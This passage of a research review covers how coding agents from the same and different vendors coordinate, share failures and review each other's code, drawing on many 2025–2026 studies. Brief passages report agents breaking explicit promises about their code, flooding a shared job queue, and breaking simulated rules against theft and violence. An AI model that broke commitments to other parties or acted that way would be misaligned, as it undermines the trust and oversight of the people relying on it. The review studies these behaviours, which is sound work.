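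Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

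A high merge rate can mean that agents have learned to work together or to stay out of each other's work. Staying separate prevents textual conflicts, but the parts still have to fit together. We can't tell from the experiment which approach makes better software, because all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

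Agents can fail to coordinate even when they can talk to each other. In *CooperBench*, pairs of agents added features to the same code. Letting them exchange messages reduced merge conflicts but did not help them complete more features. Pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent given both features. Agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late to be useful and broke explicit promises about their code. Broken promises are a particular concern for truces, which last only while every agent keeps to them.

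### Would agents from different vendors do better or worse?

In both of Anthropic's experiments, all agents in a run used the same model and harness. Xu and colleagues found that overlapping agent work on public GitHub also comes mostly from a single platform, so this setup is realistic. But Anthropic expects that agents outside experiments "won't all be Claudes".

Mixed groups may well do worse. A truce needs every agent's agreement, so if agents keep the habits they showed among their own copies, one that always escalates could prevent two conciliatory ones from settling. The Claude agents also negotiated through commit messages and text files. Another vendor's agent might not look there, or might ignore instructions from an unfamiliar agent, which is usually sensible. Training may not help much. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that companies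 will train their models to coordinate, but mainly with agents from the same provider. It describes the outlook as much less certain for agents from different companies with competing interests.

The agents may also lack a common operator. Two copies of Claude working for one company can ask the same manager which language to use. When two agents work for different companies, nobody has authority over both, and their human operators may not know of each other.

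On the other hand, identical agents tend to make the same move at the same time, which can make a conflict worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Agents with different habits might not all escalate at once. If one gave up early, the conflict could end before much damage was done, though that agent's user still wouldn't get what they asked for.

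### Mixed groups in games and simulations

Nobody appears to have repeated the migration experiment with agents from different vendors. The closest studies use games and simulations, mostly with smaller or older models.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents cooperate when their interests align. Two agents had to find a path through a small maze and agree on every move, but about half the squares were hidden from each agent. Almost all models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Pairs from different vendors usually did no better than the stronger model did with its own copy. Some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-mini, did worse than either model did with its own copy.

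The odds of disagreement between copies of one model were about 0.6 times those for mixed pairs. Some failures came from mismatched conventions, as when one agent gave a square's position as row and column and the other read it as column and row. This happened even between two copies of Grok 3, so a common vendor does not guarantee common conventions. The agent that went first often set the format for both. A clear opening message from a strong model helped weaker ones considerably, but a strong model brought in later helped less the longer two weak ones had already been talking.

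*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which individual and group interests conflict. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster may wipe out everyone's remaining units. The pool reaches exactly 120 if everyone contributes 2 in every round. The researchers tested one model from each of five vendors, first in groups of copies of the same model and then in 1,500 games that mixed two models.

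Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2, and its groups never missed the target. But when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach the target with a Qwen player because they contributed more than they had to. Mixing models helped in some cases. Groups of six Qwen players almost never reached the target, but groups of five Qwen players and one Grok player reached it in most games.

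A model's performance with copies of itself was therefore a poor predictor of how a mixed group would do. The outcome depended on whether one model's habits could accommodate another's. A similar failure could happen at the club. If A always leaves the final test run to the next agent and B assumes the tests have already passed, neither runs them.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer simulation. Ten agents lived in each of five virtual towns for 15 days, under rules that forbade theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different vendor's model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke these rules.

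| Model | Among its own copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, none in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and three in the mixed town. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), populations of Gemini 2.5 Flash turned aggressive more often than populations of GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude 4.6, though the models differed in size as well as vendor.

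Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, which can make it better or worse. The evidence that other agents made Claude worse is very weak, since its agents broke the rules 3 times in 8,168 actions in the mixed town and never in their own. Grok improved much more, but that result comes from three agents in one mixed run. Grok's own town died out within four days, so its 4.6% rule-breaking rate comes from a society that was collapsing. The mixed town had fewer Grok agents to provoke each other, so it may never have begun to collapse.

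## Do coding agents from different vendors make the same mistakes?

When models from different vendors write the same program, their versions fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, though less often than several versions from one model. A second agent can only help on inputs where it doesn't make the same mistake, so these shared failures weaken a common reason for mixing vendors, the hope that one agent will notice what another missed.

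### What independent failure means

Suppose the tennis club has agents A and B each write a function that calculates a member's bill, then runs both functions on 1,000 past bookings. A's function gets 100 bills wrong and B's gets 50 wrong. The two fail independently if B's function is equally likely to fail whether or not A's did. The chance that both fail on a booking is then the product of their separate chances, 10% × 5% = 0.5%, or an average of 5 bookings out of 1,000.

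The phi correlation measures how far two programs depart from this. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how the correlation φ combines with the separate failure rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

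For the club's two functions, this gives:

| Phi correlation | Bookings that both get wrong | Bookings that only B gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 0 |

Comparing the two functions' answers always exposes the errors in the last column, because A's answer is right and B's is wrong. Even at a correlation of 0.3, A's version is also wrong on half of the bills that B's gets wrong. Phi can't reach 1 in this example because A's version fails twice as often as B's, and it is undefined if one program never fails. Phi also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. If both functions get a bill wrong but give different amounts, comparing them still reveals an error.

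### Why separate authors fail together

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen author fails on x. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two programs both fail with probability E[θ²]. Since E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ), whenever θ varies between inputs, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

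The effect can be very large. Say 1% of the club's bookings fall on days when the clocks change, half of all authors mishandle those bookings, and every author handles the rest correctly. The average program then fails on 0.5% of bookings. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the clock-change bookings, which is one booking in 400. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on only one in 40,000.

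An ambiguous specification has the same effect. As long as the club's rule for bookings that end at eleven is unclear, the bookings that depend on it are hard inputs, even though the programming is easy.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the chance that both programs fail on the same input is E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance is large if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

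It therefore matters whether agents from different vendors actually work differently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how differences in the way people work lead to differences in their programs, which should lead to different failures. But two vendors may train their models separately and still get similar code, and code that looks different can still fail on the same inputs.

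### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Engineers relied on separately written programs to fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If each program fails rarely and independently, the majority answer should almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students received the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter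 the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. That is about ten times as many inputs with shared failures as the 126 or so expected from the programs' individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

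The students came from two universities, and in a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both. One such fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students measured the angle at one of the points but forgot that it can be either 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. The program by the student with the most experience of real-time systems also contained several of the common faults.

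Knight and Leveson attributed the errors to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and of rounding in computer arithmetic. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested, exposing its ambiguities. They concluded that the benefit of N-version programming may be much smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the technique is useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

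Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. It used five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) and a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the exact text of the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

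More than half of these programs (27) never failed, including all 11 written with Codex. The rest failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

Ron and colleagues then calculated phi for every pair of programs. They treated two programs as coming from the same agent if the harness was the same, even if the models differed.

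| | Different harnesses | Same harness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 907 | 221 |
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 158 | 52 |
| Failed on exactly the same inputs (phi = 1) | 87 (55%) | 34 (65%) |
| Zero or negative correlation | 50 (32%) | 6 (12%) |

More than half of the different-harness pairs with a defined correlation therefore failed on identical inputs. Changing harness seems to have helped a little, since these pairs were also more likely than same-harness pairs to have no positive correlation. But the table contains less evidence than 210 independent pairs would, because only 21 programs failed at all. A group of 16 programs with identical failures would produce 120 of the 121 perfect matches, and one or two more programs in that group could noticeably change either percentage.

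Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles, but for a long, flat triangle the circumcircle can be far larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), while their circumcircle has a radius of 13. With a given radius of 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

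This mistake is hard to catch with random tests because it seldom changes the answer. It appears to do so on 419 of the million inputs, so a program that contained it had about a 92% chance of passing all 200 acceptance tests. Programs with obvious bugs are rejected early, so the errors that remain are more likely to be subtle ones that several authors made. Knight and Leveson offered a similar explanation for their own results.

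The experiment covers one small, self-contained problem whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have trained on the same discussions of it or the same faulty solutions. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program for each combination of harness, model and language, so another run could give different counts.

### Does voting help anyway?

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is worthwhile even though the failures are correlated.

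Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56% of all failures by the 48 programs. The other 47 programs average 173 failures each, compared with 387 across all 48.

Nearly all the failures that remain after voting seem to come from the circle mistake. The published totals closely match what would happen if 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. The 5,406 groups with at least two of those programs would then fail on all 419, which alone would bring the average to 131 failures per group. On this reading, if the worst program is excluded, voting would lower average failures from 173 to about 123, a drop of 29% instead of 66%. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

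Voting still reduces the risk of relying on a very unreliable program. One program failed 10,469 times, whereas no group of three failed more than 419 times. Littlewood and colleagues similarly describe diversity as insurance against ending up with an unusually unreliable program. Any of the 27 programs that never failed would be better than an average group, but a developer can't know in advance which ones they are.

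The voting results also don't show whether it matters that the programs came from different vendors, because Ron and colleagues did not compare mixed groups with groups from one vendor.

### One model or several?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the mistakes of models rather than full agents. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

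The table shows the share of the possible gain from majority voting that each group of three programs achieved. Suppose the average member of a group solves 80% of problems, and a majority vote would solve 90% if the members failed independently. The possible gain is then 10 percentage points. If the vote actually solves 84%, the group has gained 4 of those points, a share of 0.4.

| What varied | Same for all three | Mixed |
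|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made by far the biggest difference. Each of the 12 models achieved more of the possible gain when combined with other models than when combined with further attempts of its own. Asking for an unconventional solution, which a developer might try instead of adding a second vendor, had little effect. Even mixed groups achieved less than half of the gain that would be possible if their programs' mistakes were independent, and groups of five programs did no better than groups of three by this measure.

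The gain was also small in absolute terms. The average program solved 88% of problems completely, while a majority vote solved 90% with three programs and 91% with five. No mixture beat the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which solved 98%. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. A weaker model may fail on different inputs, but it also adds its own errors.

These percentages leave out the programs that failed the basic tests, about 41% of the total. The calculation of what independence would allow also assumes that every test is equally hard. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from tests that are hard for every model, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, and is not evidence that the models reason alike.

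Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. In one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of them were wrong for the same reason. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of the actual layout. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make their mistakes look more different than they are.

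Some mistakes did depend heavily on the model. In another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models. The strongest models never made this error. A second vendor's agent could help with a mistake like that, but so could a stronger model from the first vendor.

The models were fairly small or old, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to DeepSeek V3.2, and unlike agents, they could not test and correct their code. Agents would probably fix many of the simpler errors before anyone compared their programs. It is unclear whether the remaining errors would be more alike or less.

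### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest earlier measurement, although it doesn't cover code. It uses multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm. When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the other leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13%.

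Whether two models came from the same company made only a small difference to how often they agreed on wrong answers. On Helm, pairs from the same company did so 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6.

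Different vendors may even offer the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain if they are unrelated.

The pattern seems to have continued with 2026 models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two responses is better. On a standard benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of five small open models, which were right only 66% of the time, had a correlation of 0.20.

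The vendor again made almost no difference. Leading models from different vendors had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07. A much weaker model is therefore more likely to make different mistakes from a leading model, but it also makes more of them.

A flawed answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong for some comparisons, every good judge will appear to make the same error on them. Errors in the key make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate judges, because those judges make fewer real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key barely changed the correlation, but they report this test only for the small open models, which make many more real errors.

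OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also made some of the same mistakes in a small study of science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them (71%, compared with an expected 38%). GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong (50%, compared with an expected 27%), a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 gave these answers consistently over many attempts, so asking it again would not have revealed the mistakes. Ding warns that some questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed.

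For code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, because weaker models made the same simple mistakes as each other. But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues took partly correct programs and compared which tests they failed. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models. Nobody seems to have tested whether the leading agents of late 2026 write the same bugs.

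Lower error correlation doesn't always reduce shared errors by much. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of open models accepted the same false claims, using classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 and the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38, but the rate of shared errors stayed at 8.4%. This is because, under their formula, two models that each err often will err together fairly often even if their errors are independent, so choosing a more accurate partner can help more than choosing a less similar one.

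### Shared failures in real repositories

When fixing real bugs, agents also tend to fail on the same ones. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined 3,492 attempts by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. The models were three versions of Claude, one of Gemini, one of GPT, and two Chinese models, all run in the same simple harness. They failed 994 times, and 45% of those failures were on 64 problems that none of them solved. If the models had failed independently at the same overall rate, we would expect fewer than one such problem.

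Shi and Assunção measured each problem's difficulty by how many of 16 other models had failed on it. This score predicted failure very well (AUROC 0.92), without any information about the attempt or the model that made it.

In an older dataset, two Llama models attempted each of 522 problems several times. The difficulty of the problem explained 53% of the variation in success, and luck from one attempt to the next explained 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a problem. The models were different sizes from the same vendor, so the result doesn't measure how much vendors differ, but it does show how easily luck can look like a special strength. If one agent fixes a bug that another could not, the other might have fixed it on a second try.

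Agents that fail on the same problem may have written different bugs. One may edit the wrong file while another finds the right file and breaks something else, and a developer who compared their changes would notice the difference. Some of the 64 problems may also have faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

Models from different vendors seem to have similar weak points. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require matching changes in several repositories. The most common reason for failure in all five models was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. It caused 44% of GPT's failures, 41% of both Claude's and GLM's, and 29% of DeepSeek's. Agents from different vendors may therefore all be prone to the interface mismatches that git doesn't detect at a merge.

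### Where shared mistakes come from

Task difficulty is the best-supported cause of shared mistakes, and switching vendors doesn't reduce it. It explains why students at different universities made the same mistakes in the 1980s, when common training data couldn't have been the cause. It also accounts for much of the pattern in Shi and Assunção's results.

The role of the specification is less certain. Ron and colleagues trace most of their agents' errors to hard or ambiguous parts of it. A few errors fit this description. The specification doesn't define how to measure certain angles, and two methods equivalent in exact arithmetic can give different answers after rounding. But the circle mistake, which caused most of the overlap, looks like a simple geometry error. A worked example of a flat triangle in the specification might still have prevented it. Clarifying the specification can prevent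 a mistake in every vendor's agent, whereas adding another vendor helps only if its agent reads the text correctly.

Shared training data is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments isolates it. Vendors don't publish their training data in full, and researchers can't retrain a leading model with part of that data removed to see which errors disappear. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of later training, in which a model learns from rewards for good judgements, on three small open models. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This type of training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the high correlation among leading models, though the vendors' own training is far more extensive.

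A shared workspace may add to the overlap because the agents no longer work independently. Knight and Leveson told their students not to discuss the project, and Ron and colleagues had each agent write its program from the specification alone. But in the club's repository, B reads A's code before writing its own. If A has calculated a bill from the wrong starting time, B may copy the calculation into the invoice page or write a test that expects the wrong amount. B then repeats A's error, even if it would have got the bill right working alone.

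For important code, the club could have each agent work alone, using only the specification, and then compare the results. However, this separation can make errors in the specification harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch errors in the requirements, which separate teams would all have built into their programs.

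## Does a reviewer from another vendor catch what the author missed?

A reviewer from another vendor catches some bugs that the author's own model misses. But in the experiments so far, much of the benefit seems to come from taking a second look or using a stronger model, and a weaker reviewer can break working code. The overlap between different agents' bugs doesn't show how well they would catch each other's, because spotting a mistake is a different task from avoiding it.

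Cross-vendor review is still rare. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents on public GitHub up to April 2026. AI agents reviewed 8.8% of them, but only 1.6% had a review from a different product. The reviewer often seems to depend on which product wrote the pull request. When Copilot's pull requests received an AI review, it came from Copilot 95.7% of the time, whereas nearly all AI reviews of Claude Code's and Cursor's pull requests came from other products.

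### Why a study must change one thing at a time

Suppose agent A writes a tennis club's cancellation code, and agent B, from another vendor, finds that it lets members cancel games they have already played. B may have found the bug because it comes from another vendor, because it started with a fresh context, without the conversation in which A settled on its design, or because it ran the code while A only read it. If the fresh context made the difference, the club could have opened a new session of A instead of paying for B.

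B's model may also be stronger, or B may have been lucky, since one model often reports different bugs each time it reviews the same code. In an example from *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), models from two families reviewed the same work and each found problems the other had missed. Only one of the models could run code, one used about twice as many tokens as the other, and nobody had run either one twice to see how much its findings varied. The paper therefore warns against attributing the different findings to model family.

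To measure the effect of context, a study has to compare the author's model in the original conversation with the same model in a new session. To measure the effect of the vendor, it has to compare the model in that new session with an equally strong model from another vendor, using the same prompt, tools and number of attempts. To measure the effect of tests, it has to keep the reviewer fixed and change only the test results it receives. No study has made all three comparisons with coding agents in a real repository.

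### Should Claude review Codex, or Codex review Claude?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex review each other's code. One agent wrote a program for each of 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The other then read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and returned a final program. Each agent also reviewed its own drafts, which shows how much a second look helps when the vendor stays the same.

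| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | | |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | | |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's reviews improved Codex's drafts, but Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse. Codex gained 21 correct programs when Claude reviewed its work and 15 when it reviewed its own, so most of the improvement didn't require a second vendor. The other six may reflect Claude's greater strength on these problems, since Claude had far more correct drafts to begin with. Claude alone also did better than either mixed pair, and it cost $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 when it reviewed Codex's work.

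Codex damaged Claude's drafts partly because the experiment required the reviewer to return a complete program rather than leave a comment for the author to accept or reject. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for calculating a running median with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues had the impression that Codex tended to rewrite drafts while Claude made small repairs, but they did not count rewrites. At least one of Claude's fixes was trivial, since it only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading Codex's program.

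In this study, a reviewer seems to help when the draft has many errors it can recognise, and can do harm when the author is the stronger model. The results don't support a general rule about which vendor should review which, because the difference between the two mixed pairs was not statistically significant and both models now have successors.

### A new session or a different model?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of context from the effect of vendor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in the original conversation and in a new session, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

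Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could easily be chance. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported a clear advantage for new sessions, but that advantage did not hold up when Song reanalysed the data. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly below a review in a new session.

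GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with the same prompt as Claude's new session, and the difference was again not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest model, scored 27.0%, so switching to a weaker model from another vendor did not help.

Claude and GPT-5.4 had similar scores but found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, which is 41% of the 85 that at least one of them found. If their findings had been independent, we would expect about 24 in common and 96 in total. The two models therefore tended to miss some of the same errors, but together they still found 85, well above the 56 or 64 that each found alone.

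A fair comparison also has to give the single-vendor option two reviews:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. (The last row leaves out one item because a review failed, and the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in the remaining items.) A team that switched entirely to GPT-5.4 would have got most of the benefit without using both vendors.

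The size of the gain is also doubtful. Claude's three new-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline result uses the best of them. The items were in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords. But Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in that run in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings. Song also discarded one run of Claude's same-conversation reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

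On code, Claude did better than the outside models. Its F1 in a new session was 40.7%, compared with at most 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.4's overall lead came largely from the tutorials, where it scored about 42% and Claude scored 24.5%. These differences are uncertain because there were only ten items of each kind, but they don't support the idea that another vendor's model is especially good at reviewing code.

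A reviewer from a second vendor can also raise its own false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a real tool or feature did not exist. If agent A uses a new option in the club's booking library, agent B may report it as an error because the option was missing from the training data for B's model.

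### How agents and people complement each other

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects, each with the pull request that introduced it. An agent reviewed the pull request without being told it contained a bug. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Copilot's command-line harness, listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

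Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people discovered the other half only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the reviewers and the agent together found 82.1% of all the bugs. The human rate of 50% comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't mean that agents are better reviewers than people. But an agent can find many bugs that human reviewers miss, and people catch some that the agent misses.

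Human reviewers were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. At the club, an agent might notice that a cancellation can fail halfway through and leave a court blocked, while a volunteer might notice that it breaks an agreement with the neighbouring school. Agents did much worse on 800 further tasks from two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

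Yang and colleagues also tested whether combining reviews from several models helps. A single GPT-5.6 Sol review found 57% of the bugs in its top five findings. Combining three of its own reviews raised this to 61%, and combining reviews from three different models, including Claude Opus 4.8, raised it to 60%. The three models were about equally strong alone, so weaker models don't explain why mixing didn't help more. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its rate to 63% at about the original cost.

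Different vendors' agents can also be misled by the same text. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An agent that confidently describes its own work may therefore mislead a reviewer from any vendor.

### What false alarms cost

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs an agent found but not how often it objected to correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had reported very high rates of such false alarms, especially when they asked a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six newer models from six vendors, using short Python and Java programs.

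Many of the rejections originally counted as false alarms may have been justified. One benchmark's tests never ran, and Farrag found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an initial check and been labeled correct. With the labels corrected, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

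When bugs are rare, even a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can reject more correct programs than faulty ones. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, a reviewer that explains and fixes would reject about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones. If an earlier review has left only one faulty program in 100, a second reviewer with the same error rates would reject about six correct programs for each faulty one. Adding another vendor's agent as a second reviewer therefore creates more work for whoever checks the findings. The bugs that remain after the first review are also probably harder to find than the ones in this experiment.

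False alarms do the most damage when the reviewer can edit the code. When the models proposed a fix for a program that was already correct, 29% of the fixes broke it or did not run. Fixes for faulty programs passed the tests 93% of the time, so the club would lose many working fixes if it banned them. The club could let B propose its fix as a separate change and merge it only if the tests pass.

False alarm rates can also differ widely between vendors. Before the final label corrections, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 27%. Some of GPT-6 Luna's extra rejections may have been justified, and a larger model from the same vendor may behave differently. For example, Claude Opus rejected 4% of correct programs, while Claude Haiku rejected 19%.

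### Do models favour their own code?

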